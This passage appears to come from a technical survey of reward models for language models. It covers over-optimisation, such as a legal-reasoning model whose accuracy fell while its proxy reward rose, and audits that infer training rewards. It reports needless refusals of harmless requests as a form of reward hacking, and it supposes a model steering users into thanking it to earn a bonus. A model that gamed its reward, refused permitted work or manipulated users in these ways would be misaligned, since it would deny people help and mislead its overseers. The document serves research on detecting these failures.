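Swamy and colleagues cite academic and industry comparisons in which the two-stage route usually does better. They favour the explanation that checking an answer is easier than producing one. A sudoku solution, for example, takes much less time to check than to find. If a good checker is simpler than a good policy, the same data may be enough to learn the checker but not the policy. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are best for some simple checker. Swamy and colleagues' experiments on summarising text gave more evidence against several rival explanations than against this one.

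*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares separate reward models with implicit ones, which use the policy's own log-probabilities as the reward and generalise less well. In one experiment, implicit models learned to check routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, without learning to produce such routes. The gap in generalisation therefore can't be explained by implicit models having to learn to produce good answers before they can recognise them.

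An explicit reward could still help to choose among answers even if the two routes produced equally good policies. In 26 of 27 settings, using Fanconi and colleagues' learned rewards to choose from 16 attempts gave better answers than choosing at random. The rewards also helped when they were learned on one set of questions and used to choose among attempts at another.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

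Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured reward hacking in language models in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained other reward models on its preference labels, and tracked the gold and trained models' scores as optimisation continued.

They measured optimisation by K, the divergence from the original policy. Dreamer 4's penalty uses the same measure, but here it is taken over whole answers. A simple way to increase K is best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score. This gives K = ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 8.0 for 8,192. The gold reward at first rose in proportion to √K, then levelled off or fell while the learned score kept rising. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that this happened with both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning.

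Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the turning point depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by modelling the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, no policy can improve on the original by more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

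where p is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a given prompt. The best of n draws from a bell curve lies at most about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. The divergence K plays the part of ln n in the first limit. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data say nothing about any others.

With p = 1, the second limit is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by little more than a third. With 600 comparisons, the second limit becomes the lower of the two when K reaches about 7. Beyond that, moving further from the original policy can still raise the learned score, but not the limit. A team should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

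Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N selection reached. With the smallest reward model, a curve proportional to √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve proportional to ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the rapid decline in returns from more data. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy, and a model supplied all the preferences.

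*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes over-optimisation in a model trained for legal reasoning. The proxy reward rose during training, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers became 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy fell early in training, dropping from 50% to 33% on a smaller test set between steps 15 and 45 of 476.

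The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new judgements as the policy changes slows over-optimisation, but that the gains shrink with each round. It also reports over-optimisation in methods such as DPO, which fit no separate reward model.

### Inferring what training rewarded

Inverse reinforcement learning can also treat a trained language model as the demonstrator. An auditor who has the model but not the reward it was trained on can then look for a reward that would explain its behaviour. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applied this to models trained on human feedback and found that the recovered rewards captured the training goals but were not unique.

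Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare the model's answers before and after training on human feedback. If training reached the best policy for its reward, with a penalty of weight β for leaving the original policy, then

R(prompt, answer) = β ln [π_after(answer | prompt) / π_before(answer | prompt)] + c(prompt)

Suppose training raised the probability of a refusal from 5% to 20% and lowered the probability of a direct answer from 20% to 10%. The log ratios of the new probabilities to the old are ln(20/5) ≈ 1.39 and ln(10/20) ≈ −0.69, so with β = 1 the training reward was about 2.1 higher for the refusal than for the direct answer.

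IR³ estimates these differences from sampled answers, without needing the probabilities:

1. For each prompt, collect one answer from the trained model and four from the original.
2. Train a reward network to pick out the trained model's answer.
3. Split the network's score into a sum of contributions from many separate features, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each answer with only a few active features.
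4. Run the network on known examples of reward hacking, and flag features that contribute far more to these than to ordinary answers.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method by auditing models whose training reward they knew. Across five rewards, the rank correlation between the inferred and true scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They also trained new policies from the original model on the inferred rewards. GPT-4 rated the new policies' answers above those of the audited models in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

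The next table shows how well the flagged features detected hacked answers. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen hacked answer scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Type of hacking | Flagged features | Training reward | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial over-optimisation test | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Needless length | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
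| Needless refusal | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The method flagged 22 features related to needless length, covering wordy elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. Retraining the model with a penalty on flagged features cut its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, and it still refused about as many harmful requests.

These results depend on having roughly 100 to 500 examples of the specific kind of hacking, so an auditor must already know what to look for. The methods in the other two columns didn't use those examples. A fairer test would include an ordinary classifier trained on them. It might detect the hacking just as well, although it wouldn't show which features the language model's training had rewarded.

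### What an audit leaves undetermined

The formula behind IR³ describes how the model's behaviour changed, and it can be read as the training reward only if we assume training reached the best policy. If training stopped early, the inferred reward differences are too small, and anything the model had barely begun to learn may be missing. An auditor who doesn't know β also can't determine the reward's scale. In the refusal example, setting β to 0.1 changes the gap from 2.1 to 0.21. Beigi and colleagues claim only to recover a reward that explains the change in behaviour, not the exact training reward.

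An audit also gives no evidence about answers that neither model produces, such as a dangerous answer that the training reward would have scored very highly.

One response is to report the uncertainty along with the reward. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a probability distribution over the weights of a reward that is linear in features of the answer. They update the distribution in rounds and treat narrowing as a sign that less ambiguity remains. If it widens, the new data may conflict with the old. High uncertainty about an answer is a reason for the auditor not to trust its score. They tested the method on a model trained to be less toxic. A new policy trained on the inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as one trained on the true reward.

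Bou and colleagues make the calculation feasible with an approximation that treats the weights as independent, which can hide some of the ambiguity. Suppose an answer's length and its number of caveats always rise together in the data, so only the sum of their weights matters. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1, even perfect knowledge of the sum leaves each with a standard deviation of 0.71. The approximation instead shrinks both standard deviations towards 0, as if the auditor knew which of the two features the training had rewarded.

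The auditor can't determine the constant c(prompt), however many answers they collect. Suppose the reward adds 5 to every answer that follows a message of thanks from the user. Like the bonus for sunny days, this bonus doesn't affect how the model learns to answer a single message, so an audit of single answers can't detect it. If a team later used the same reward to train the model over whole conversations, the model could earn the bonus by steering users into thanking it.
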